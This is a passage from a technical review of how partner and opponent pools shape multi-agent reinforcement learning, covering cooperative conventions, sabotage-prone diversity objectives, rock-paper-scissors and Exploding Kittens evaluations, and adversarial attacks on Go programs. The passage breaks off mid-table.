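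The designer can avoid this by minimising the learner's worst regret against any opponent. Regret is the best possible payoff against an opponent minus the learner's actual payoff. Demanding 5 has a regret of 0 against the first bot and 2 against the second. Demanding 2 has a regret of 3 against the first and 0 against the second. The solution is to demand 5 in 60% of games and 2 in the rest, which gives an average regret of 1.2 against each bot. To calculate regret in a larger game, researchers have to estimate the best possible payoff against every opponent. That usually means training a specialist for each one, as Q-Mixing does.

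## Partner pools in cooperative games

In a common-payoff game, two partners can give the learner conflicting training signals even though all players receive the same reward. This happens because partners can follow different conventions, which are arbitrary choices that work only if everyone makes the same one, such as which side of a corridor to keep to.

Suppose two players each pull a left or a right lever, and both get a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Half the partners in the pool always pull left, and the other half always pull right. A learner that pulls left with probability p has an expected reward of p with a left-puller and 1 − p with a right-puller, so its average is 0.5 whatever p is. If a single logit sets p, the gradient is p(1 − p) with a left-puller and −p(1 − p) with a right-puller. The two gradients have a cosine similarity of −1 and sum to zero, so the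 learner never changes. If 60% of the partners pulled left, the learner would drift towards always pulling left and fail with the other 40%.

Self-play avoids the conflict, but the learner ends up with an arbitrary convention. If the partner pulls left with probability q, the learner's payoff rises with p, its own probability of pulling left, at a rate of 2q − 1. In self-play q equals p, so once p is even slightly above 1/2, pulling left gives a higher payoff, and training raises p until both copies always pull left. A run with a different random seed may settle on the right. Each policy then earns 1 with its own copy, but two policies from different runs have only a 50% chance of matching. Researchers call the score between separately trained agents the cross-play score.

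With repeated rounds, the partner's first pull reveals its habit. The table shows the average payoff per round over ten rounds.

| Learner's strategy | With the pool | With a copy of itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always pull left | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Guess once, then copy the partner's first move | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Guess each round until the levers match, then stay | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Copying the partner's first move is the best response to this pool, and over more rounds it earns close to 1. But if two copies of that policy start on different levers, they swap levers and then fail to match in every later round. Training with a pool of rigid partners teaches a learner to follow, which can fail with a person who is also trying to follow.

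### Independently trained partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) built a pool of partners from self-play agents, whose arbitrary conventions can differ between random seeds. Their method, fictitious co-play, trains 32 agents by self-play from different seeds and keeps three snapshots of each: one from before training, one from when the agent reached half its final reward, and one from the end. The learner then trains with partners drawn uniformly from these 96 frozen policies. The earlier snapshots stand in for less skilled partners.

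Fictitious co-play was tested in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two cooks fill pots, plate soup and deliver it for a shared reward. With a partner that imitated human play, the learner's team delivered 10.6 soups a game, compared with 4.7 when the training pool left out earlier snapshots of the partners. With an untrained partner, the team delivered 8.6 soups with snapshots in the pool and 1.0 without them. Once the pool had snapshots, varying the partners' network designs did not improve results further. In a study with 114 people, teams that included a fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soup, and participants preferred it to agents trained by self-play or with a model of human play. Training a whole population together was also less effective than fictitious co-play, because agents that share a reward tend to settle on the same convention.

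Training partners with different seeds doesn't guarantee enough variety. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a game where four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different goal, so there are 4! = 24 ways to assign agents to goals. Fictitious co-play agents scored 987 with copies of themselves but only 236 with agents from other runs.

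A pool can also give the learner too little practice in one role. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) found in *PopGen* that most partners in their fictitious co-play pool for Overcooked fetched onions. The learner rarely had to fetch them in training, and with new partners it never put an onion in a pot. Its team earned nothing when it played with its least compatible partner.

Not every shared task has this problem. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five separate self-play runs did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. This may be because driving involves fewer arbitrary choices than working together in a kitchen.

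### Partners trained to fail with others

If random seeds don't supply enough conventions, a researcher can reward new ones directly. Each new partner trains to score well with itself and badly with the existing members of the pool. For a new policy π and an existing partner μ, the objective is

$$(1-\lambda)\,U(\pi,\pi) - \lambda\,U(\pi,\mu),$$

where U is the team's payoff and λ is the share of games played with μ. A low score with μ is supposed to show that π has found a different convention. But π can also lower that score by playing badly on purpose:

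1. At the start of each game, the training code picks the partner, a copy of π or μ, and reverses the sign of the reward if it picks μ.
2. Suppose π can serve a finished soup worth r points. Serving it earns +r with a copy of π and −r with μ, although the kitchen looks the same. If h is the probability that the partner is μ, given everything π has observed, serving is worth (1 − 2h)r on average.
3. With λ = 1/4 and no clues, h is 1/4 and serving is worth r/2. The reversed rewards cancel part of the payoff, as in the common-payoff case of an opponent scored by two objectives, but π still learns to serve.
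4. An odd opening move can supply a clue. If π puts a plate in a strange place and only a copy of π would pick it up, the partner's response moves h to 0 or 1.
5. When h is 0, serving is worth r. When h is 1, it is worth −r, so π earns more by blocking the kitchen.

The updates no longer conflict, because π behaves differently with each partner. Opponent inference usually makes a learner more adaptable, but here it produces a partner that cooperates only with itself. A learner that trains with this partner in a pool gets no useful practice, because the team will fail whatever the learner does.

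Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, measured this self-sabotage in a card game where players can see their partner's cards but not their own. They trained agents with the objective above and counted how often each one played a card it could tell was unplayable. The agents did this between 1.1 and 2.4 times a game with the partners they had trained to fail with, and about 1.6 times a game with other partners, so they were sabotaging games with any partner they didn't recognise as themselves.

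Their remedy redraws the partner at every move, in simulated continuations of the game. It also resamples the hidden cards as if that partner had made all the earlier moves, so an agent can no longer identify its partner from the history. Sabotage fell to 0.1 instances per game or less, close to the rate of ordinary mistakes. The method works only in turn-based games with hidden information and public actions, and it takes a lot of computation.

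Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) call the identifying move a handshake in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. Their method, CoMeDi, adds training games that begin with a random mixture of moves from both pairings and switch without warning to self-play with normal rewards. An agent that sabotages the game after a failed handshake may therefore lose reward.

They tried this in a game where two players on a short line score by landing on the same spot and lose heavily by stepping off the end. Without the mixed games, the new agent stepped off in 16% of its games with the earlier agent. With a moderate weight on the mixed games, it never stepped off in those games and scored perfectly in self-play. With double that weight, it played exactly like the earlier agent in 24% of their games together.

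In a kitchen where two cooks have to move around a ring, 25 people averaged 3.68 points with an agent trained on CoMeDi's pool, 2.48 with one trained on a pool without mixed games, and 2.08 with a self-play agent. However, 20 of the 25 mostly followed the convention that plain self-play had already found.

Hiding the partner's identity can't prevent all sabotage. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a game where each player moves once and both receive the payoff in the table.

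| | Column plays C | Column plays D | Column plays E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row plays A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Row plays B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The game has two good conventions, A with C and B with E, and players who mix them up earn 0. If the column player in the A–C team switches to D, it does worse whatever the row player does. Its score falls by 0.1 with its own teammate and by 1 with a player who chooses B. Training will still favour D if the weight on failing with B is more than a tenth of the weight on succeeding with A. Neither player sees anything before moving, so there is no signal between teammates to disguise.

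### Rational policy gradient

Lauffer and colleagues instead require every partner to be a best response to at least one possible policy. C is a best response to A, and E is a best response to B. D is never a best response, so the rule excludes it.

Rational policy gradient tries to enforce this by giving the opposing goals to different networks. Each partner meant for the pool is a base agent, and it has a manipulator that plays with it during training. The base agent only ever tries to maximise its own payoff. The manipulator tries to shape what the base agent learns, so that the finished base agents do well with themselves and badly with each other. Let θ_i be the parameters of base agent i and φ_i those of its manipulator. With two base agents, one round of training goes as follows:

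1. A temporary copy of each base agent takes a learning step to earn more with its manipulator:

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_i} U(\theta_i, \varphi_i).$$

2. The updated copies play with themselves and with each other. The training code scores the results with an objective O, which rewards high self-play scores and low cross-play scores.
3. Each manipulator changes in the direction that raises O:

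$$\varphi_i \leftarrow \varphi_i + \beta\,\nabla_{\varphi_i} O(\theta_1', \theta_2').$$

This gradient passes back through step 1, so it measures how a change in the manipulator's play would alter what the base agent learns.

4. The real base agents take an ordinary learning step with their manipulators.

In the game above, a base agent learns to play C if its manipulator plays A, and E if its manipulator plays B. No manipulator can make D worth learning. Only the manipulators' objective subtracts the cross-play score, so a base agent never earns more by sabotaging a game. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

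Base agents also play a small share of their games with each other, again to maximise their payoff. Otherwise a manipulator could lower the cross-play score by leaving its base agent unprepared for normal partners. But if this share is too large, the manipulators lose their influence.

The results suggest that sabotage made earlier pools look more diverse than they were. The table compares results in Overcooked's small "cramped room" kitchen for the new method, CoMeDi, and direct training for low cross-play.

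| Method | Self-play reward | Cross-play reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct training for low cross-play | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Rational policy gradient | 240 | 240 |

In cross-play, the agents trained by the two older methods blocked the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish. The high cross-play reward for rational policy gradient suggests that this kitchen has few truly incompatible conventions. In a game where players score by collecting coins of the same colour, rational policy gradient did find two conventions, one for each colour. When agents with different conventions met, each started with its usual colour, then adapted and earned a partial reward.

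Designers can use the same technique to look for weaknesses in a finished policy. An ordinary attacker in a common-payoff game refuses to cooperate, which reveals nothing about its partner. One self-play agent earned 240 when paired with itself in the cramped room. A rational attacker held the team to 4.6 by walking counterclockwise, because the agent expected partners to walk clockwise. A designer could fix that flaw by adding counterclockwise partners to the pool.

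Diverse training doesn't remove every weakness. In a version of the coin game where players can't see each other, agents trained for diversity with rational policy gradient averaged 0.98 in training but only 0.25 against an attacker that looked for conventions that another agent could handle but they couldn't. Agents trained directly against rational attackers scored at least 0.72 in the same test.

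The method also has practical drawbacks. Training two base agents takes about twice as long as training one, and adding manipulators roughly triples that time. Estimating the manipulators' gradients requires large batches, and there is no proof that the base agents will end up rational. Lauffer and colleagues tested their agents with other agents but not with people.

### What to put in the pool

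Experiments published by Teiletche and colleagues in 2026 give some guidance on how varied a pool needs to be. They used PopGen, in which a language model describes different ways to play and then writes each one as a program. The researchers kept the pool at eight partners but changed how many were distinct, filling the other places with copies. With one or two distinct partners, every learner failed completely with at least one of the scripted partners used for testing. With three or more, the average reward with the worst partner rose to as much as 39. Adding a fourth distinct partner raised the average reward across all partners by 34%, and further ones added little.

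Those numbers apply to one game with four test partners. In the main comparison, the reward with the worst partner also varied greatly between runs, averaging 31 with a standard deviation of 45. Still, the experiment supports choosing partners by the jobs they leave for the learner, because training with eight copies of a partner that fetches onions teaches the learner no more about teamwork than training with one.

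Kang and colleagues vary the partners by penalising them for going near chosen states, such as a particular corridor. Each partner still tries to complete the task, so it finds another route instead of sabotaging the game. In the game with four goals, their agents scored 957 with agents from other runs, compared with 236 for fictitious co-play. The choice of states matters, because a partner that can't go near the ingredients is useless. In one kitchen, choosing the states at random lowered the cross-play score from 168 to 119.

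The learner spent half its games with these restricted partners and half with copies of itself. The score in that kitchen fell to 69 without the copies and to 38 without the restricted partners. The robot-handover system in *When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026) similarly chooses the current partner half the time and one of up to eight snapshots otherwise.

In a study with 40 people, the agents trained by Kang and colleagues scored highest in all five kitchens. The researchers tuned their own method separately for each environment but used the published settings for the other methods, which may account for part of the lead.

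A larger measured difference between partners doesn't necessarily make a better pool. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how much partners' action probabilities differed in the same situations. CoMeDi's pool scored 0.43, fictitious co-play's 0.31 and their own 0.30, yet their agent earned more with 73 human participants than agents trained by the other two methods. Partners can differ on this measure because they take different routes to the same cooking pot or because one of them sabotages the task.

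The learner in that study also trained across thousands of generated kitchens and learned to predict what would happen next, so its success can't be credited to the partner pool alone. It had never trained in the two kitchens used for the human tests, while most of the agents it was compared with had trained in each one. In a simpler game where two agents must meet at the same goal, self-play across many layouts was not enough to teach an agent to handle unfamiliar conventions. It earned only about half as much when both the partner and the layout were new.

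Another option is to give partners human limitations. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) builds partners with limits on perception and movement based on research on human physiology. Agents trained with these partners performed just as well when test partners were generated differently, whereas fictitious co-play agents did worse. The simulated partners behaved somewhat like real players but varied less, and the planned test with people had not yet taken place.

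## How the pool affects robustness to new opponents

A learner can beat every opponent in its training pool and still lose to an unfamiliar one. Researchers can test for this by playing the trained policy against held-out opponents, which it never met in training. They can also play every agent in a group against every other and record the results in a cross-table, or freeze the policy and train an exploiter to beat it.

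Testing against held-out opponents shows only how the policy does against those opponents. A cross-table reveals forgetting and cycles, but it can miss a weakness that the agents share because they were trained by the same method. An exploiter can find a weakness that nobody thought to test for, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the policy has none.

### What a pool score and a rating leave out

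The worst result against a pool gives only a lower bound on exploitability. For a policy π in a zero-sum game with value v, and a pool P,

$$\max_{o \in P}\big[v - u(\pi, o)\big] \;\le\; \max_{o}\big[v - u(\pi, o)\big].$$

Exploitability measured against a pool covers only the pool's members, so it can be lower than the true exploitability. Adding opponents to the pool can raise the measured value but never lower it. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always plays rock has a measured exploitability of 0 if the pool contains only rock and scissors players. Its true exploitability is 1, because paper beats rock.

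A single rating also hides which opponents an agent tends to lose to. Suppose A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. Each agent wins half its games, so Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts that every match will be even. Whichever agent a developer picks, one of the other two will beat it 70% of the time.

### Forty-three bots that play rock-paper-scissors

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that measures both how much a player wins and how easily it can be exploited. Its opponents are 43 bots from programming competitions held in the early 2000s. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, so scores run from −1,000 to 1,000. Some bots always play rock or follow the digits of pi, while others search their opponent's past moves for patterns. Random play is safe but, on average, wins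 nothing even against weak bots. A player that tries to predict its opponent can win more, but its own moves may become predictable.

The benchmark records a player's average score against a randomly chosen bot and the most that any of the 43 bots wins from it. The combined score is the first number minus the second.

| Player | Average score | Largest loss to any bot | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
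| Greenberg, winner of the second competition | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder, winner of the first | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL, trained with the bots | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| 70-billion-parameter language model, not trained on the game | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Uniform random play | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Always rock | −610.2 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.2 |

The true exploitability of uniform random play is 0, but its benchmark score is 9.3 because the largest of 43 noisy averages is usually above zero. A pool score is therefore a strict lower bound on exploitability only when it is averaged over enough games to remove this noise.

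Lanctot and colleagues trained eight exploiters against each bot, using two learning algorithms with four lengths of memory, to measure how much weakness the existing bots fail to expose. The best exploiter won an average of 420 points, compared with 316 for the best of the existing bots. The pool therefore exposed about three quarters of the weakness that training exposed, and a better exploiter might have exposed more.

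Training against some of the bots helped against unfamiliar ones. A learner trained and tested on all 43 bots averaged 220 points. When it trained on 33 and played the other ten, it averaged 120 to 130 across 50 different choices of the ten. An agent that used the same algorithm but trained only against another learner averaged 16 against the full set. Training on bots probably carried over to new ones because many of them look for similar patterns. A network trained to predict the moves of 30 bots could predict about 56% of the moves in games between the others, compared with a third for guessing.

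PopRL combines the two kinds of training. It plays some matches against another learning copy of itself, to expose its weaknesses, and the rest against random members of the pool. It also learns to identify which opponent it is facing. Its low exploitability is weaker evidence of robustness to new opponents than it seems, because the bots used to measure it were the ones PopRL had trained against.

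### Exploding Kittens and the share of fixed opponents

Because the bots were split at random, the ten held-out bots are similar to the other 33. Developers often have a harder problem, in which the eventual opponents come from a different source. Ananda Kumar studied this problem with Exploding Kittens agents trained in a league. Most agents first imitated a set of teachers, which were agents or bots prepared beforehand, and then played 1.25 million league games. The pool gained a snapshot of the learner every 10,000 games and kept every snapshot.

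Recipes A and A-plus use the same teachers and the same 30 fixed opponents, which include earlier agents, a rule-based bot and a player that moves at random. They differ in one setting. In A-plus, each time the code draws an opponent, it has a 40% chance of considering only the fixed ones. Without this setting, snapshots crowd them out. By the end of training the pool holds about 125 snapshots, so a uniform draw would choose a fixed opponent only 19% of the time. (The league actually makes most draws with prioritised sampling.)

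The table shows the actual share of games played against fixed opponents under each recipe. Ananda Kumar ran each recipe twice, once with GRPO and once with PPO, and the ranges cover both runs.

| Recipe | Teachers | Fixed opponents in pool | Share in first tenth of training | Share in last tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Five algorithms and a rule-based bot | 30 | Not logged | Not logged |
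| A-plus | Same as A | 30 | 94–95% | 58–60% |
| B-grpo | Six GRPO checkpoints | 26 | 88–91% | 30–31% |
| B-ppo | Six PPO checkpoints | 26 | 87–88% | 28–31% |
| D | None | 1 | 41–45% | 3% |

Ananda Kumar added the log after recipe A had finished, but the sampling rule allows a rough estimate of the missing figure. If ordinary draws choose a fixed opponent with probability s, the share in A-plus is

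$$0.4 + 0.6\,s.$$

A final share of 58% to 60% implies that s was about 29% to 33%. Recipe A probably ended near 30% too, although its learner had different win rates and so would have drawn somewhat different opponents. The setting therefore roughly doubled the learner's practice against fixed opponents late in training.

The 20 best agents from all the recipes then played each other, with 2,000 games per pair. Each also played 1,000 games against the random player, 1,000 against the rule-based bot and 200 against each of two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. The language models received the same information as the trained agents, written out as text.

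| Recipe | Average rank in playoff | Win rate against rule-based bot | Win rate against random | Language models' win rate (lower is better) | Agents in top 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-grpo | 5.4 | 93.2% | 89.6% | 11.6% | 9 |
| D | 10.0 | 94.8% | 90.2% | 12.4% | 2 |
| A | 14.0 | 95.4% | 89.7% | 14.8% | 5 |
| A-plus | 17.7 | 97.3% | 93.9% | 7.3% | 3 |
| B-ppo | 18.0 | 91.0% | 85.9% | 13.0% | 1 |

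A-plus did best against all four outside opponents but finished near the bottom of the playoff between trained agents. Ananda Kumar suggests that A-plus learned to handle unfamiliar play from its fixed opponents, while agents that mostly played their own snapshots learned to beat agents like themselves. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by trying several values of the setting.

The setting accounts for only part of the poor rank of 17.7, because recipe A already averaged 14.0 without it. The gap between A-plus and B-grpo is much larger, but it also reflects different teachers and a different pool. The setting's benefit against the language models is more striking than the loss in rank, since they won half as often against A-plus as against A.

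That benefit may have little to do with unfamiliarity, though, and may instead come from more practice against weak players. The random player and the rule-based bot were both in A-plus's training pool, so only the language models were held out, and both were weak. Qwen won 50% of its games against random play, and Gemma won 66%. Both rarely used one of the game's strongest moves, which passes an attack back to the opponent with extra turns added. Many of the fixed opponents in the pool were also weak, because the teachers had trained only against random play. Testing A-plus against a strong held-out opponent would help show whether the benefit extends beyond weak players.

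The share of fixed opponents also doesn't explain the whole order. Recipe D played almost no fixed opponents by the end, yet the language models did worse against it than against A. The B-grpo agent that won all 19 of its playoff matches beat the language models in 92.2% of games, practically the same as A-plus's 92.5% to 92.8%, so an agent can apparently do well both in the playoff and against the language models.

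The comparison also rests on very few training runs. All ten runs used the same random seed, and all 20 playoff agents came from the GRPO runs. A-plus's three agents are checkpoints of one run, and A's five are checkpoints of another. Thousands of test games measure those agents precisely, but a second pair of runs could still give a different result.

### Two ways to count wins

An Elo-style rating can favour an agent with a serious weakness, because high win rates against weak opponents raise the rating. In an earlier round of the same tournament, with 50 agents, the final agent from recipe A won the most games (58.5%) but ranked only eighth by number of opponents beaten. It won 76% of games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest. The playoff champion's win rates in that round ranged more narrowly, from 49% to 70%.

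Among the top 20 agents in that round, 15% of all trios formed a cycle in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. If a coin toss decided every match, the figure would be 25%. Luck in nearly even matches could explain some of these cycles, but not all of them. In 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent won often enough that the 95% confidence interval excluded an even result. Chance alone should produce fewer than five such upsets.

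Among the 20 playoff agents, rank in the playoff did not predict rank against the language models (the correlation was −0.12). Ananda Kumar recommends publishing a rating, a match record and results against outside opponents together.

### When a fixed opponent is the whole pool

A-plus still played about 40% of its late games against its own snapshots. Training against a single fixed opponent gives much worse results against new opponents. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) trained one simulated robot only against a baseline bot and another against a changing pool of up to 25 opponents, which initially included the same bot. The first robot beat the baseline bot by an average score of 14.5 to 0.1, while the second beat it by 6.1 to 0.2. When the two robots played each other, the first lost by 0.7 to 14.3.

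This is a clear case of overfitting, although Orsula describes only one agent of each kind. If both robots had been tested only against the baseline bot, the specialist would have looked like the better player.

In MARSHAL, Yuan and colleagues made a similar comparison with language models but tested them on new games. They trained the models either by self-play or against a fixed expert opponent. The table gives normalised scores for the models trained on tic-tac-toe. Paired scores are again for moving first and second.

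| Test game | Self-play | Fixed opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.3 / 32.1 | 88.0 / 42.0 |
| Connect Four | 30.7 / 14.9 | 20.4 / 5.7 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.2 / 3.4 | 63.2 / 28.8 |
| Leduc hold'em | 58.4 / 27.7 | 47.4 / 35.6 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 |

The fixed-opponent model was better at its own game and worse on six of the eight scores from other games. The two exceptions were both for moving second at poker. A model trained against a fixed opponent at Kuhn poker did far worse, scoring exactly zero in every other game. This suggests that it no longer produced valid moves in those games, which is a different problem from having learned a narrow strategy.

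These tests do not measure robustness to new opponents in a familiar game. Yuan and colleagues tested their agents in competitive games against strong search programs or equilibrium players, so the tic-tac-toe specialist may have faced a similar opponent in training and testing. The results are compatible with the Exploding Kittens experiment. A fixed opponent can add something that snapshots lack, but a learner that faces only that opponent gets little training in anything beyond playing it.

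### The latest opponent or the whole history

Two studies from 2026 compare pools in which the opponents also learn. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller for two simulated wind turbines. Turning the front turbine slightly can steer its wake away from the one behind and raise their total power. An adversary tries to prevent this by falsifying the sensor readings within set limits, such as 10 degrees for wind direction.

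The researchers tried three ways to train the controller:

- Against only the latest adversary, followed by training a new adversary against the updated controller.
- Against all past adversaries and ordinary sensor noise, with an equal chance of each.
- At the same time as a single adversary, with both learning continuously.

The best controller from each method was then tested against the strongest adversaries from all three. The controller that had trained against only the latest adversary did best. Even in its worst case, it produced 7.9% more power than turbines that simply faced the wind. A controller that had trained only with random sensor noise lost 39% in its worst case.

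This result seems to contradict the usual argument for keeping old opponents. The controllers trained against the latest adversary did forget, and some became poor at handling accurate readings or ordinary noise and had to relearn those skills later. The controllers trained with all past adversaries handled those everyday conditions best in nearly every round, but they had less practice against new attacks. By the eighth round, the newest adversary supplied little more than a tenth of their training episodes.

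Choosing the best controller from many rounds also favours a method whose results vary widely. Quick and colleagues warn that different random seeds would almost certainly give different results, and they used only five wind conditions for each test. The study is good evidence that an adversary can find errors that random noise misses, but much weaker evidence that the latest adversary is the best opponent to train against.

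*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared opponent pools in a drone chase, where a pursuer tries to keep an evader in its field of view and the evader tries to escape. Each role trained against the latest opponent, a uniform sample of past opponents, or a sample that favoured past opponents the learner often failed against. Every role received the same amount of training data, and each method had two runs in the main comparison.

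Training against the latest opponent caused clear forgetting. In one run, the pursuer at update 10,000 kept the evader from the same update in view 73% of the time. By the end of training, at about 30,000 updates, the pursuer kept that same evader in view only 54% of the time. In the other run, the figure fell from 71% to 43%. Yet the final pursuers kept their current training partners in view 91% and 79% of the time, so a developer who looked only at the latest match-up would have missed the forgetting.

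When Tang and colleagues tested agents from three training methods against each other, those trained against only the latest opponent had the best average both as pursuers and as evaders. The pursuers' lead depended on their results against evaders trained the same way, and half of those match-ups paired a pursuer with the evader it had trained alongside. Against evaders from the other two methods, the best pursuers were those that had practised most against opponents that had beaten them.

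Training against past opponents helped evaders more when they faced a scripted pursuer, which none of the three methods used in its main training. The scripted pursuer kept evaders in view 12.3% of the time if they had trained against only the latest opponent, 6.1% if they had trained against uniformly sampled past opponents, and 5.3% if they had trained with the sampling rule that favoured failures. There was no clear difference between the learned pursuers when they faced scripted evaders.

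| Experiment | Better against other learned agents | Better against scripted opponents or in ordinary conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploding Kittens, A and A-plus | No guaranteed share for fixed opponents | 40% chance of drawing only fixed opponents |
| Wind turbines | Latest adversary only | All past adversaries and noise |
| Drone chase | Latest opponent only, on average | Past opponents for evaders; no clear difference for pursuers |

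The studies disagree about which pool is best partly because they test against different opponents. A pool that keeps up with the newest learned opponents gives the learner more practice against strong, current strategies, while a broader pool preserves skills that those opponents no longer require. This pattern is only suggestive, because the turbine experiments used one run per method and the drone experiments used two, but it is a reason not to choose a pool by its average score against whatever test opponents happen to be available.

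### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched specifically for an opponent that the learner couldn't handle, which none of the tests above did. The learner was KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by self-play. They trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo and let the adversary query KataGo's network to predict replies. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it didn't imitate KataGo's style.

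The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, it won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. The researchers blocked this attack with a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary against the protected version.

The second adversary exploits a deeper weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late to prevent the capture. This cyclic attack beat KataGo in more than 97% of games at a search level well above human strength, and in 72% even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

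Amateurs beat the adversary, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. These results form a cycle among players of very different strength, although earlier work had suggested that cycles become less common near the top of a game. Ordinary self-play can miss this weakness because a strong player has no reason to play the adversary's strange opening moves, so the learner rarely practises the positions that result. The attack also worked against some other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it.

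### Adding attackers to the training

If self-play never visits the dangerous positions, the obvious remedy is to start some games from them. KataGo's developer did this with positions typical of the cyclic attack, using them in 0.08% of self-play games at first and later in a few tenths of a percent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested networks trained this way, and the one from December 2023 never lost to the original adversary.

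Tseng and colleagues trained a defender and an attacker in alternation for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It usually learned to beat that attacker in more than 95% of games. They also built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's, to test whether the network's design caused the weakness.

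New attackers beat every defence. The table shows how often they won and how many positions the defending program examined for each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo reaches superhuman strength when it examines about 64 positions per move.

| Defending program | New attack | Positions per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Another cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
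| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic attack with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic attack with a long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack with several small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. The other attacks in the table are all versions of the ring attack.

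The defences did make attacks harder. More search cut the new cyclic attack's success rate against the December 2023 network to 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same research group. The attacker that made long rings won only 4% of games when the nine-round defender examined 4,096 positions per move. But that attacker had trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation. The attacker from the ninth round had used 26%, and it was still dangerous at much higher levels of search.

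The final defender still beat all the earlier attackers, so forgetting does not explain these failures. It had learned to handle the rings it had seen but not the general danger they shared. To a person, the new versions look much like the old ones and are no harder to defend against, so a developer who reviewed the training set might reasonably conclude that it covered cyclic attacks.

Whether a pool protects only against the kinds of opponent it contains depends on what counts as a kind. In the rock-paper-scissors benchmark, a learner kept more than half its reward against bots it hadn't trained with, but those bots weren't chosen for their ability to beat it. A new Go attacker, by contrast, trains until it finds a version of the attack that the defender gets wrong, so even small gaps in what the defender has learned can be decisive. Testing against randomly held-out opponents therefore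 can't replace testing against an opponent trained to exploit the learner.

Outside games, too, a model that resists one attacker can still be vulnerable to a retrained one. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an attacker against a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Training the network further cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. After retraining, the attacker found a new weak point in a different part of the input.

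The strongest Go programs may still have the weakness. In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could beat the best programs, even after giving them a nine-stone head start, by pretending to be bad players and making chaotic moves. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported his remarks, which are not a controlled test and don't identify a particular version of KataGo.

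KataGo remains very hard to beat in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, became the first professional to win an official game against it, with a two-stone head start, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reported that he then won the deciding game of their three-game match. The adversary of 2022 was a much weaker player than Shin but did not need a head start to beat KataGo.

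Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a far larger and more varied set of attackers, perhaps with a population method such as PSRO. Their nine rounds produced attackers that all used some form of the ring, so the experiment doesn't show what a broader pool could achieve. The main obstacle is that finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender to resist them, so a larger pool would require a more efficient way to discover new attacks.

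## How the pool affects exploitation, collusion and cooperation

In zero-sum games such as Go or poker, the learner gains what its opponent loses, so a policy that does better against every opponent is also harder to exploit. In other games, the highest score can come from exploiting a trusting partner, cooperating, or colluding in a way that harms someone else. The pool strongly influences which of these a learner learns to do.

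### Three pools in the prisoner's dilemma

The table again uses the eight-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation earns both players 3 points and mutual defection earns both 1, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player 0. The table shows a best response to each of three pools and how that response scores outside its pool. Each cell gives the learner's total, then the other player's.

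| Pool | Best response | Against the pool | Against a copy of itself | Against a permanent defector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
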